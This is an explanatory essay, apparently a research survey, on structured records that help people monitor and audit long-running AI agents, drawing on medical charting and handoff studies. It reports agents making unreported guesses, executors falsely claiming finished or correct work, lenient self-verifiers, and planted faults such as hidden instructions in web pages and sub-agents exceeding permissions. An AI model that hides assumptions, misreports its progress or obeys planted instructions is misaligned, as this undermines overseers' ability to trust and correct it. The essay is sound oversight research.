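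Pakhomov and Nijkamp built a system that turns such a log into a record with four layers. The bottom layer is an append-only ledger. A program reads the transcript as it grows and converts each piece into one typed event, such as a message, a tool call or a result. It links each result to the call that produced it. Long texts stay in the original file, and their events contain an excerpt and a fingerprint, which is a short code computed from the full text that would no longer match if anyone changed a character. The program sets aside and counts any lines it can't read.

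The log format repeats a message's token count on every piece of that message, so adding up the counts on all the lines would have overstated one session's tokens by a factor of 3.49.

The next layer, the fold, goes through the events once, in order, and updates a small set of values after each one, much as a bank turns a list of transactions into a balance. The result contains the goal, the agent's current activity, any calls still waiting for an answer, counts, and the files the agent has touched. It also contains "facts", values taken from tool results and labelled with their source. When the store of facts is full, the fold drops the oldest values but keeps their count and sum.

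The third layer is a set of short summaries, one for each turn, each with a version and a status of current, possibly out of date, or replaced. The versions are necessary because some events make sense only afterwards. If a user interrupts the agent, the log shows only a call with no result, which could just be slow, until the user's next message makes the interruption clear. The system then writes a new summary and marks the old one as replaced, without deleting it, so an auditor can still see what an overseer saw before the correction.

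The top level has two views. The overseer gets a web page with the goal, the current activity, warnings, counts, and summaries that link back to the log. The page also shows the point in the log up to which it is current and the number of unreadable lines. The agent gets a compact block of text with similar contents. The harness rebuilds this block every five steps and supplies it along with the last five steps in full. Both views come from the same computed state, so the overseer doesn't rely on an account written by the agent.

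Fixed rules can find only what somebody wrote a rule for. In the billing job, a fold could report both invoice counts, the 416 new rows and the edit to the copying script. It would miss that the euros were a guess, because that fact appears only in the agent's reasoning at lines 41211 and 41212, not in any tool result. The totals are just as limited, because the fold keeps sums. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp set a task that alternately added and subtracted numbers, the sum was of no use to the agent.

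### Eleven requirements for a computed record

Pakhomov and Nijkamp developed the fold by repeatedly running it, tracing failures to missing properties and adding a test for each property. This produced eleven requirements.

| Requirement | Failure that led to it |
|---|---|
| 1. Carry values, not references | The agent kept reopening files that its view named but didn't quote |
| 2. Keep every occurrence of a value | Thirty numbers with the same label overwrote one another, leaving one |
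| 3. Never cut silently | The view left out older values without a warning, and totals came out wrong |
| 4. Tie each value to its source | Equal numbers from different files merged into one |
| 5. Calculate running totals by rule | The agent made slips when it added 30 numbers at the end |
| 6. Preserve totals when dropping old values | In longer runs, a full store lost the early numbers |
| 7. Count a file once, even if the agent rereads it | One rereading added 65 to the total |
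| 8. Use one fixed set of labels | A model that extracted the values gave the same quantity several names |
| 9. Allow for refusals | A safety filter refused about 37 of 85 batches of harmless machine text |
| 10. Check extracted values against the original wording | The extracting model invented a value of 41 |
| 11. State what a total already covers | The agent added the latest number a second time |

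Requirements 8 to 10 apply only if a language model extracts the values. Pakhomov and Nijkamp added this option for logs in which facts are written as sentences, because their fixed patterns couldn't extract them. Using a model makes the record less predictable, since the same text may give different results in different batches.

The first requirement came from a view that listed the files the agent had read but not their contents. The agent kept rereading the files and scored 0.20 on a short task. It scored 1.00 once the view included the values. An entry for the billing job that read "invoice counts: see lines 41208 and 41210" would have the same fault. An auditor needs those line references, but a successor also needs the counts themselves.

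The third came from a view that displayed the latest 40 of about 61 values and didn't indicate that any were missing. The agent added up the displayed values and got the wrong answer. Pakhomov and Nijkamp then repeated the mistake in a milder form, using a heading that described the list as complete when the store had already dropped its oldest values. If a billing record has room for ten open problems and the job has fifteen, an overseer will likewise assume that there are ten.

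The eleventh is the subtlest. In five of 30 runs, the agent's view contained the right total, but the agent wrote down a wrong one. It could also see its last five steps in full and couldn't tell whether the total included the newest file, so it added that file's number again. Pakhomov and Nijkamp changed the view so that every total is followed by a statement of what it already includes, naming the last source counted. When they repeated the five failed runs, all five succeeded. The billing agent could easily make this mistake. If the harness had already updated its total to 1,204,967 and the agent added the 416 new rows again, the record would show 1,205,383 invoices.

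Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe the requirements as hypotheses, and most of the failures occurred in tasks they had written themselves, chiefly long chains of additions. They didn't remove the requirements one at a time to find out which matter most. Still, the first, third and eleventh apply to any summary that somebody has to act on, including one written by a person.

### Records that a verifier has to accept

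A computed record can show that the agent ran the copying script, but not whether the result meets the user's request. In two designs from the summer of 2026, a separate verifier judges that. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) splits the work among a manager, an executor and an auditor, all language models with different permissions.

The manager maintains the task state and can't use the computer. It writes a contract for one piece of work, which sets out the goal, the tests for completion, the boundaries and any relevant earlier findings. The executor starts with an empty context, does that piece of work and writes a report. The auditor also starts with an empty context. It reads the contract and the report, but not the executor's reasoning or action log, and inspects the files, programs and screens for itself. It isn't allowed to change anything, and if the harness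 detects a change during the inspection, the audit can't count as evidence of completion.

The task state contains requirements, artifacts (things the agent has made or changed) and facts about the environment. Each entry is marked as completed, pending, blocked or untrusted, and refers to the audit report that supports its status. All the requirements start as pending. After each round, the manager updates the state, which in slightly simplified form works like this:

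```
next state, decision, next contract
    = manager(original task, current state, all audit reports)
```

The manager does not receive the executor's report. An executor can write that it has finished, but that claim enters the state only if an auditor finds evidence for it. The "decision" is to continue, stop because the task is complete, stop because nothing more can be done, or ask the user for information or permission.

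In the billing job, the contract might require copying the 416 missing invoices without writing to the live database, and set matching invoice counts as the test. The auditor would then count the invoices in both databases. If one row had failed to copy, the requirement would stay pending and the next contract would cover that row. Every new executor would also receive the Friday limit as a boundary, so the limit wouldn't be lost if a summary left it out.

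Ma and colleagues give several examples of claims that can look true when they are false. In one task, the agent had to apply proper heading styles to a document. Large bold text looks like a heading on the screen even if the file classes it as ordinary text, so the auditor read the underlying file and confirmed the style of all 15 headings. In another task, an executor saved a picture of the wrong screen under the right filename. A check that the file existed would have passed, but the auditor opened the picture, and the manager assigned a new round to capture the correct screen.

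Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *StructAgent*, take more of the decision away from the agent. Their state also has three parts: the current requirements, useful values such as file paths, and the evidence that a verifier has collected. A planner chooses the next goal and an actor attempts it, but neither can mark anything as done. The harness sets the status of each requirement from the verifier's decision:

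```
new status =  verified      if the verifier confirms the requirement
              invalidated   if the verifier finds that it no longer holds
              old status    otherwise
```

Under the second line, a requirement loses its verified status if a later edit overwrites a file that the verifier had approved. A feature list can also record this kind of reversal, but only if a later session retests the old feature.

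At the start of a task, a model lists the required outcomes. The list includes only milestones, meaning results that would force the agent to redo other work if they were lost, not individual clicks. Each outcome has a description, a hint about what evidence to look for, the other outcomes it depends on and, where possible, a specific check. The seven kinds of check include searching a file for certain text, comparing a web address, examining spreadsheet cells and running a read-only command. A clear yes or no from the check overrides the verifier's impression of the screen, which counts if the check is inconclusive.

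When the verifier accepts an outcome, the harness stores the method, the reason, the evidence, the verifier's confidence and the step number. This gives an auditor more information than a line number would, because it shows how the verifier reached its decision and often lets the auditor repeat the check. The record also lists failed approaches so that the agent's successor can avoid trying them again.

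Wu and colleagues add a final audit when the planner reports that the whole task is finished. The final auditor gets the user's original words and the evidence, but none of the planner's reasoning, and must try to refute the claim. In one spreadsheet task, the agent had to enter the host cities of 21 conferences and stopped after eight. The final auditor rejected the claim that the task was finished, and the agent then filled in the rest.

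In both designs, a model also writes the list of things to check, and this audit guards against that weakness. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that if the manager misreads the task, the auditor may confidently confirm a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues tell their final auditor to trust the user's text over the checklist for the same reason.

The final audit would probably not catch the problem in the billing job, though. The user asked for all the billing data, both counts match, and every invoice has a currency. An auditor that can't see the executor's reasoning is harder to persuade, but it also can't see the guess at line 41211. Unless the executor reports the guess or a requirement covers currencies, the 416 invoices will look ordinary to the auditor.

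A separate verifier may still be too lenient. By default, both teams use the same model to do the work and to check it. Anthropic's early evaluators found real faults, then justified approving the work anyway, and Anthropic had to rewrite the prompt several times before their judgement was acceptable.

### A log of what moves where

All these records depend on information that has passed through several stages. The agent reads a file, a summary condenses what it read, a memory file preserves part of the summary, and a later session acts on what was preserved. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes that the harness log each of these transfers.

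They distinguish four places where an agent's information can be: the working context, the transcript, the environment that the agent acts on, and a persistent memory that carries notes from one run to the next. Information moves between them in eight ways:

- The agent observes something in the environment.
- The harness assembles a prompt from instructions and stored notes.
- The harness compacts older text.
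- The agent writes to its memory.
- The harness merges older memories.
- The agent acts on the environment.
- The harness rolls back to an earlier state.
- The agent delegates work to a sub-agent.

Each movement can let in unchecked content, lose something in rewriting or, in a rollback, restore only part of what it should. The harness writes one record per movement, with six groups of fields. Suppose it compacts the billing transcript on Friday morning:

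| Fields | Example: compaction on Friday at 09:12 |
|---|---|
| Type of movement, step, session, time, code of the previous record | Compaction, step 2,640, with the code of record 9,817 |
| Who acted, for whom, and under what approval | The harness, for the database manager; no approval needed |
| What went in, with its source, trust level and sensitivity | Lines 1–57,800, including the manager's instructions and confidential customer data |
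| What came out, with the same labels and a pointer to the full text | A 600-word summary; full transcript in storage |
| Checks, their results and the limits in force | Invoice total kept (exact match); Friday limit kept (judged by a model) |
| For actions and rollbacks, the saved versions of files, transcript, memory and model server | Not applicable |

The code in the first row is a fingerprint of the previous record, so altering an old record breaks its match with the next one and makes the tampering visible. The agent has no write access to the store. Shah and Kathrotia don't claim protection against an operator who can rewrite the entire chain. The fingerprints show only that nobody has changed an entry since the harness wrote it, not that the entry is true.

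The fifth row separates two kinds of check. A program can confirm that "1,204,967" appears both before and after compaction, but a model has to judge whether "leave live data alone for now" still expresses the Friday limit. Shah and Kathrotia suggest extracting the user's limits from the original instructions, storing them separately and comparing every new summary with that list. If a limit is missing, a fixed rule would block or repair the summary.

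Source labels matter most when the harness merges memories, because merging can turn "the agent assumed euros" into "the invoices are in euros", which presents an assumption as fact. If the label "agent's assumption" stays with the note, the agent can see in the next session that the currency still needs confirmation.

Approvals have a similar problem. Suppose that on Saturday the manager approves one switch to the new database, and the harness crashes and retries. The agent may treat the same approval as permission for a second attempt, so the record counts how often the agent has used each approval. The last group of fields covers another hidden failure. A rollback can restore the files while the model's server keeps its cached version of the abandoned conversation, which can still influence the next decision.

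These logs can be used to find the step where a fault began, and Shah and Kathrotia traced nearly all the faults planted in a test. But unlike a task-state record, a movement log has no field for progress or open problems, so an overseer who wanted to know whether the billing job would finish by Saturday would have to work that out from thousands of entries. The log is more useful as a source that the short record's evidence pointers can refer to.

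### The billing record, line by line

A designer could combine these methods in one record. Suppose that on Thursday, shortly after the copy, a verifier counts the invoices in both databases. The record might then look like this:

| Field | Entry on Thursday at 14:40 | Who writes it | Evidence pointer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Move all billing data to the new database by Saturday, 20:00 | Harness, copying the user's instructions | line 1 |
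| Limits | No change to live customer records before the backup on Friday, 22:00 | Harness, copying the user's instructions | line 1 |
| Progress: invoices | Verified: both databases hold 1,204,967 | Verifier, after counting both | lines 41231–41234 |
| Progress: payments | Pending | Harness, because no verifier has accepted any | none |
| Activity | 1,912 tool calls, none waiting for a result; no write command sent directly to live_db. Covers everything through line 41236 | Harness, by counting | lines 1–41236 |
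| Open problem 1 | 416 invoices had no currency; the copy gives them euros, which nobody has confirmed | Agent | lines 41211–41215 |
| Risk (problem 1) | Customers who pay in another currency will get wrong bills after the switch | Agent | line 41211 |
| Rejected repair (problem 1) | Setting the currency in live_db, which would break the Friday limit | Agent | lines 41211–41212 |
| Next step | Ask the finance team about problem 1; start on payments | Agent | none |

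The harness copies the goal and the limits word for word, so the agent cannot soften them in a summary. The verifier's count replaces the total the agent added up earlier that afternoon. The problem is numbered, as in Weed's method, and the risk, the rejected repair and the next step all refer to that number.

The activity entry includes the word "directly" because the harness detects that the agent ran copy_invoices.py but not what the script did, which could include writing to a database. To be sure that the live records are untouched, the database manager would need the database's own log.

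The agent wrote the entries that a person needs to act on. The lines from the harness and the verifier are the easiest to trust, but none of them shows a problem. If the agent had left out problem 1, the rest of the record would still be true, and the job would look healthier than it does now. Checking can keep false claims of progress out of the record, but it is much less effective at ensuring that the agent reports problems.

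### How far Weed's format fits

Some parts of these agents' records closely match Weed's. His data base, the standard set of questions for every new patient, resembles the initializer's survey before the work starts. He required every order to belong to a problem, much as the contracts of Ma and colleagues cite the entries they are meant to advance. Audit reports and session updates serve as progress notes.

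The problem list fits worst. Anthropic's features, Ma and colleagues' requirements and Wu and colleagues' outcomes all describe a finished job, and a model writes most of them before the work begins. Weed's list contained whatever the doctor found wrong, and it grew as the doctor found more. The problem of the missing currencies first appeared on Thursday, so a feature list written on Wednesday doesn't include it. The manager in Ma and colleagues' design could record the problem as a fact. It can also stop to ask the user a question, but only when the work can't continue without an answer, and here the guess about euros allowed the work to continue.

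A SOAP note also fits only in part. Tool results and the verifier's checks are objective findings, the agent's view of what they mean is an assessment, and the next contract is a plan. The executor's report is closest to the subjective section, since it is a first-hand account that nobody has confirmed. But a doctor has to record a patient's pain without confirming it, because the pain is the reason for the visit and the patient is the best authority on it. An executor is a poor authority on whether it has succeeded, so its claims should stay out of the state until somebody has checked them. In the billing job, the finance team and the customers are the better counterpart to the patient, because they know things about the 416 invoices that neither database contains.

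Weed also expected a problem's title to change as people understood the problem better. Suppose the finance team replies on Friday that 390 of the invoices are in euros and 26 are in Swiss francs. On Weed's list, "416 invoices have no currency" would become "26 Swiss invoices show the wrong currency", so the next person would know what to repair. On a list of features, the entry "the new database holds every invoice" would not change, and "passes" would still be set to true.

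## Is a structured record quicker or more accurate to audit?

Weed complained that nobody could audit the old charts, so an audit is a fair test of his format. Auditors look up facts, such as how many invoices an agent has copied, and try to notice mistakes that nobody has pointed out to them. The experiments so far suggest that a structured record can make looking things up much quicker, at least when its designer foresaw the question. There is very little evidence that it helps people notice mistakes.

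### Fletcher's experiment

In a 1974 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Robert Fletcher compared problem-oriented medical records with traditional charts. He rewrote four cases in both formats, keeping the content and length equal. Thirty-six house staff (junior hospital doctors) read the records, answered ten factual questions and looked for errors in the patients' care. The format made no statistically significant difference to their speed, the accuracy of their answers or the number of errors they recognised.

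Fletcher's doctors audited ordinary charts about as well as they audited the structured charts Weed proposed, which is hard to reconcile with Weed's complaint about ordinary charts. However, a study of this size could miss a modest advantage for structured charts.

Weed's defenders could fairly object that Fletcher gave both versions of the chart the same facts, when in a real hospital the format changes what doctors write down. An auditor can't find an allergy the doctor never recorded, however the chart is arranged. *Use of computer-based records, completeness of documentation* compared doctors who kept computer-based records with doctors who kept paper ones. An expert panel gave the computer users 1.53 points out of 2 for documenting the relevant facts about the patient behind their decisions, against 1.07 for the paper users. The computer users also scored higher for the decisions themselves,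 3.63 out of 5 against 2.50. They had volunteered to use the computer, so they may already have been more careful doctors, but the Dutch forms that prompted doctors for allergies had a similar effect.

Rewriting the cases also removed the mess that Weed had complained about at Emory. Somebody who rewrites a case has to read all of it and decide what belongs, so Fletcher's traditional charts were probably tidier than real hospital charts. Because he matched the two versions for length, the experiment couldn't show whether a short record is better than a long one, which is the main question for anyone auditing an agent's log.

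The remaining test covers only arrangement, and moving the same sentences under different headings probably does little for an auditor. If a structured record helps, it has to be because the headings prompt the writer to include facts they would have left out, or because the record lets the auditor skip most of a much longer document.

Later medical studies mostly varied something other than the record's structure. Stratmann and colleagues (1982) compared 69 matched pairs of handwritten and computerised records for audit. All of them used Weed's problem-oriented format, so any difference within a pair would be due to the computer. *Evaluation of Electronic Medical Record (EMR)* timed clinicians who audited nearly 300 records at a large sexual health clinic. They needed 36 seconds to understand a paper record and 37 seconds for an electronic one. The electronic notes averaged 113 words and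 the paper notes 65, so the auditors took in more text in about the same time. Handwriting may explain some of that, since they couldn't fully decipher 11% of the paper records. They judged the quality of care to be about equally good in both.

Saaristo and colleagues asked Finnish surgeons to grade dictated and program-written notes, but didn't plant errors to see whether the surgeons would find them. Their study therefore doesn't settle the question either.

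### Questions about a log that nobody can read in full

The difference in length that Fletcher removed is present again in agents' logs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp built a test, COMPREHEND, to measure how much their computed record helps someone monitor a run. It uses the twelve very long working sessions described earlier, with language models reading in place of human overseers.

A program generated up to six questions about each session, 70 in all. They asked what the user had last requested, how many turns the session had, which tool the agent used most, which files it touched, what the last error was and which tool calls were still waiting for a result. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, answered them from one of three texts. One was the end of the raw log, up to a limit of 100,000 characters. Another was a "flat log", a condensed version of the whole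 run with the same limit. The third was the compiled view, the page of goals, counts and summaries that the overseer sees. A program then marked the answers. These are the results for Sonnet 5:

| Text | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, files touched | Tokens read over twelve sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the raw log | 0.48 | 0.13 | 779,000 |
| Flat log | about 0.62 | 0.71 | 479,000 |
| Compiled view | 0.87 | 1.00 | 57,000 |

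With the compiled view, the model got far more answers right than with the raw log and read about a fourteenth as many tokens. The choice of text also mattered more than the choice of model. Haiku 4.5 scored 0.85 with the view, at a total cost of 8 cents, while Sonnet 5 scored 0.48 with the raw log, at a cost of $2.37. This result is encouraging for using a cheap model to monitor an expensive one.

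The raw log did badly mainly because the model received so little of it. The limit left roughly the last 1% of the median log, so the model could not list files the agent had touched days earlier. The raw log scored 0.83 on identifying the user's latest request, the one question for which the end of the log is the right place to look.

The flat log is a control for coverage, since it condenses the whole run. The model read eight times as much text from the log as from the view. With the log, it got a good part of the question about files right but scored zero on the number of turns, which it would have had to count. So the view's advantage comes from providing the counts in advance as well as from covering the whole run.

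A competent engineer auditing a log that long would search it instead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't test a reader that could search the raw log, and they name this as the natural next comparison. I would be surprised if such a reader scored as low as 0.48, since counting turns or listing edited files takes one command in a log with a regular format.

 

The more serious limitation, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp state themselves, is that they designed the questions and the view together. The view displays the answer to each question under its own heading, so a program that looked up the six fields would have scored close to 1.0 without any model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also point out that designers can make a record as short as they like by leaving out whatever the test doesn't cover. One of the six questions measured almost nothing, because the answer was "none" in eleven of the twelve sessions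 and every text scored 0.92 on it. Without that question, the gap widens to 0.85 against 0.39.

In a repeat of the test on twelve artificial sessions, which anyone can regenerate from the study's code, Sonnet 5 scored 1.00 with the view and 0.67 with the raw log. The gap was smaller than in the original test because these sessions were about a tenth as long, so the limit hid less of each.

None of the questions was about whether the agent had done anything wrong. In the billing job, the database manager could use a view like this to see in seconds how many invoices the agent has copied. The manager could check just as quickly whether anybody has confirmed the currency, but only if the record has a field for it.

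### What people miss when they check an agent's work

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to find mistakes. They ran three studies at Microsoft Research, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm, using Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that works in a web browser. The interface shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

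In the first study, participants ran three assigned tasks at the same time. With the agent's help, they made errors in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe searches, and ten of twelve calculations of how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

In the wrong pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held two. A faithful summary of that log would have led the participant to the same error sooner. The participant could have caught the error only by checking the shop's own page.

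In the aquarium task, as with the euros in the billing job, the agent filled gaps with reasonable guesses, and nothing on the screen showed an error. In six runs the agent couldn't find the price for a child, so it estimated one. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Two participants caught this, one because the agent happened to ask and the other because they were watching at the right moment.

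For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A "citation" summary was a short text with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed what had to be true for the answer to be right and the assumptions the agent had made, without describing the process. Participants judged whether a finished answer was correct and could also open the full log.

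| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

Each summary came with its own tasks, so some of the difference may be due to chance differences in task difficulty. The reasons participants gave are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked sensible. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". A flowchart can easily make a process look sensible while hiding the step where the agent read the wrong number. The specification avoided some of this problem, but participants felt lost without an account of what the agent had done, and they returned to the full log more often than with either of the other summaries. When asked which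 display would best help them check an answer, they ranked the full log first on average, although they liked using it least.

### The final study in detail

The third study tested a display that combined the best parts of these. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, from actual runs of the agent using OpenAI's GPT-5. For four answers they had the ordinary log with its screenshots and final summary, and for the other four they had the same log with a structured overview attached. The overview marked each requirement of the task as met (green tick), unknown (yellow question mark) or contradicted (red cross), and listed the agent's assumptions below. Clicking on any item showed the participant highlighted lines in the log and the matching screenshot as evidence. The researchers varied which tasks came with which display so that neither display got the easier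 tasks.

Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely. They answered yes or no and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The effect sizes below are Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread in the data. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Measure | Log only | Log with overview | Effect (g) | 95% interval |
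|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when the participant caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when the participant accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

People who caught an error did so about 40 seconds sooner with the overview than with the plain log, but the interval includes zero, so the difference could be chance. Accuracy barely changed. The published averages imply that participants missed the error in 11 of 24 judgements of wrong answers with each display. The small rise in overall accuracy with the overview came entirely from two correct answers that people using the plain log had rejected.

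People who missed an error felt more confident. The interval barely excludes zero and twelve people is a small sample, but this is the result that should worry anyone designing a record for overseers. Someone who has just read down a column of green ticks has less reason to look again or ask a colleague than someone who is unsure.

The researchers wrote the overview by hand and followed the agent's own account, so they ticked some requirements that the agent had falsely claimed to meet. That was a sensible choice, because a record generated from the log would repeat the same false claims. Ticks from a separate verifier might have produced a better result, but none of these studies tested that.

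Participants also tended to check what was easy to check. They redid the arithmetic, or confirmed that a screenshot matched the text beside it, and missed the error elsewhere. One accepted a result because the planning steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense, though all of these can make sense even when the job has gone wrong.

The study may understate how much an overview could help. Many participants used their five minutes to do the task themselves, which would narrow any gap between the displays. Several said they would never go to such trouble in ordinary work, and they couldn't if they had four days of database work to check. But a person who can't redo the work relies more on the ticks, so the false confidence might also grow.

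The list of assumptions looks like the most promising part. In the second study, some participants found errors by reading it, and one preferred the specification because it was the only summary that stated what the agent had failed to find. In the final study, two people suspected, as an auditor should, that a short or empty list was leaving things out.

### Tracing a failure to the step that caused it

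Sometimes the overseer already knows that something went wrong and wants to know where it started. This is hard to find in an ordinary log, because the damage often appears long after the cause. Models scored very low when researchers first tested them on this task in 2025. On Who&When, a collection of logs from failed runs by teams of agents, the best of three initial methods identified the responsible step in 14.2% of cases. On TRAIL, a set of logs in which people had marked the errors, the best model scored about 11%. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. Shah and Kathrotia report that DeFA, a newer method published in October 2026, beat the other methods its developers tried on Who&When by tracing a failure backwards through a graph of which events depended on which.

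Shah and Kathrotia tried to make the problem easier by having the harness log what moves where. They tested these transfer records on 240 multi-step runs. Half of the runs were sound, and in the other half they planted one of six kinds of fault, with 20 runs of each. In some, a web page carried hidden instructions and a forged label of its origin. In others, compaction dropped one of the user's limits, a merged memory lost the label showing how far to trust it, or the agent reused an old approval after a rollback. The remaining faults were rollbacks that left old data on the model's server and sub-agents that exceeded their permissions.

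| Log | Faulty runs detected | Sound runs flagged by mistake | Exact step located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard trace of the agent's activity | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, checked by fixed rules | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, with model checks added | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The standard trace raised so many false alarms because it doesn't store approvals. In that log, switching the company to the new billing database looks the same whether or not the manager agreed to it. The fixed rules failed only where compaction had dropped a limit phrased in ordinary words, with no name or number for a program to match. Adding a model to compare meanings caught most of those cases.

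Shah and Kathrotia also removed parts of the records to see which ones mattered. The share of faults they could locate fell to 48.3% without the links from each piece of information to its source, to 65.0% without the approvals and server details, and to 83.3% without the comparisons of text before and after a rewrite. An evidence pointer does the same job as the source links on a smaller scale, so this result is the best evidence so far that pointers are worth the effort of keeping.

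The 98.3% figure is weak evidence of how well the records would work on live tasks, though, because Shah and Kathrotia chose the faults and picked kinds that their records were built to expose. They ran the test under controlled conditions and say that a broader evaluation on live work is still needed. Good results on planted faults may not carry over to real work. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's alarms found all 48 faults planted in artificial logs with no false alarms, but misfired on their real sessions. The 98.3% also isn't comparable with the 14.2% from Who&When, which comes from different logs with failures that nobody designed.

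These records wouldn't flag the guess about euros, because nothing was lost or forged in transit. The agent read the data correctly, and the records don't check the decision it made afterward.

### Which questions need the transcript

A record and a transcript are good for different questions, and it helps to go through them for a particular job. Suppose the manager sits down on Sunday to audit the billing migration:

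| Question | Best place to look | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How far did the job get? | Record | Somebody foresaw the question and did the counting in advance |
| Did the agent leave out anything it was told to do? | Record, then transcript | An action that never happened leaves no line to search for |
| Where did a known fault start? | Full log with links to sources | The cause may be days before the damage |
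| Why did the agent choose euros? | Transcript | The reasons are in lines 41211 and 41212 |
| Did the agent make other guesses? | Transcript and the data | The record contains only the guesses that the agent reported |

A record may improve on a transcript most in helping auditors catch omissions. Shah and Kathrotia cite a safety test for coding agents in which neglected duties outnumbered forbidden actions. Models acting as guards found at most 49% of the problems in coding and command-line work. A list of requirements written at the start gives the auditor something to compare the work against. With only the transcript, the manager would have to remember that the agent was supposed to copy the payments as well, and then notice that it hadn't.

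Engineers can add structure to a long log, so an auditor with a question about a particular event doesn't always have to choose between a long log and a short record. Shah and Kathrotia's Agent Flight Recorder stores every action as an entry with fixed fields. On artificial workloads, queries that used those fields were more precise than text searches for questions about safety checks and about which agent had delegated what. This kind of structure avoids the main danger of a summary because it omits nothing to save the reader time, but it still depends on recording the right things. When other researchers replayed existing agents' logs through an automatic rule checker, the logs rarely included approvals and never included times, and the checker flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

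The last question in the table is the hardest, and participants in the aquarium task failed it. Suppose the agent also filled in some missing postcodes without mentioning it. Reading the record will probably make the manager more confident. To find the postcodes, the manager would need to search the agent's reasoning for words like "assume" and "simplest", and compare a few dozen customers' records in the new database with those in the old one.

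## Does a structured handoff help whoever takes over?

An auditor can spend a whole Sunday on the billing job, but a doctor starting a night shift gets two or three minutes for each patient and must then treat that patient based on what the day doctor said and wrote. Several researchers who study these handoffs have counted errors and injuries, which hardly anyone did for Weed's charts. In June 2026, two researchers ran a comparable test on agents. They interrupted a coding agent at 181 points and measured how much work its successors had to do.

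### The five parts of I-PASS

The best-studied format is I-PASS, which American paediatricians and their colleagues designed for junior doctors at the end of a shift. The departing doctor covers the first four of its five parts, aloud and in writing, and the arriving doctor supplies the fifth. This table gives invented examples, and the right-hand column assumes that the billing job passes to a new agent on Thursday evening.

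| Part | On a children's ward | In the billing job |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | Stable, but needs watching | On schedule, with one unconfirmed guess |
| Patient summary | Aged four, second day of pneumonia, needs less oxygen than yesterday | All invoices copied; 416 had no currency and now have euros |
| Action list | Check the blood test at 22:00 | Ask the finance team about the 416; copy the payments |
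| Situation awareness and contingency plans | If she needs more oxygen, order an x-ray and call the senior doctor | If finance names another currency, correct the new database and leave the live one alone |
| Synthesis by receiver | The night doctor repeats the main points and asks questions | The new agent restates the Friday limit and its next step before it acts |

The billing record shown earlier has no fields for the last two rows. Its "Risks" field lists the possibility that wrong bills may go out, but a contingency plan would also include what the successor should do about it. The synthesis is the only part that lets the departing doctor check whether the incoming doctor understood. A harness could require a new agent to restate the user's limits and then check the answer against the original instructions, but none of the agent experiments below included that step.

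### Fewer errors in nine hospitals

Amy Starmer and her colleagues introduced the I-PASS handoff programme on children's wards at nine North American hospitals and reported the results in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014). They measured errors at each hospital for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, and then measured again for six months at the same time of year. A research nurse read the ward's medical records five days a week and collected reports from staff. Two doctors who didn't know which period an incident came from then decided whether it was an error and whether it had hurt anyone.

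| Rate per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that no one could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. Unpreventable harm, in the last row, did not fall sharply, which suggests that these drops weren't simply due to the nurses searching less thoroughly in the second period. Handoffs took no longer, at about two and a half minutes per patient.

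Handoff documents improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. One hospital cut its error rate from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions, and without that hospital the overall fall would have been about 17%. Medication errors, about half of the total, barely changed, even though the new documents were more likely to list the patient's medicines. Errors in taking a history or examining the patient fell from 43 to none. A better handoff is unlikely to eliminate a whole category of error, so something else may also have changed, perhaps how people classified incidents.

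The form was also only one of seven parts of the programme. The junior doctors attended a two-hour workshop, spent an hour role-playing handoffs and had a computer course to complete. Senior doctors learned to teach the method, then watched real handoffs and gave feedback. Each hospital ran a publicity campaign with a logo and posters. Starmer and her colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which parts mattered most.

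An earlier study by the same group suggests that the particular headings matter little. The group first tried a different mnemonic, SIGNOUT?, on two wards of one hospital (McCarthy, Motala and colleagues, 2025, *Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions*). Errors fell from 33.8 to 18.3 per 100 admissions, a bigger drop than I-PASS later achieved. But the group had also moved handoffs to a quiet, private room and merged the separate handoffs of different junior doctors into one for the whole team, and either change might prevent errors even without a form.

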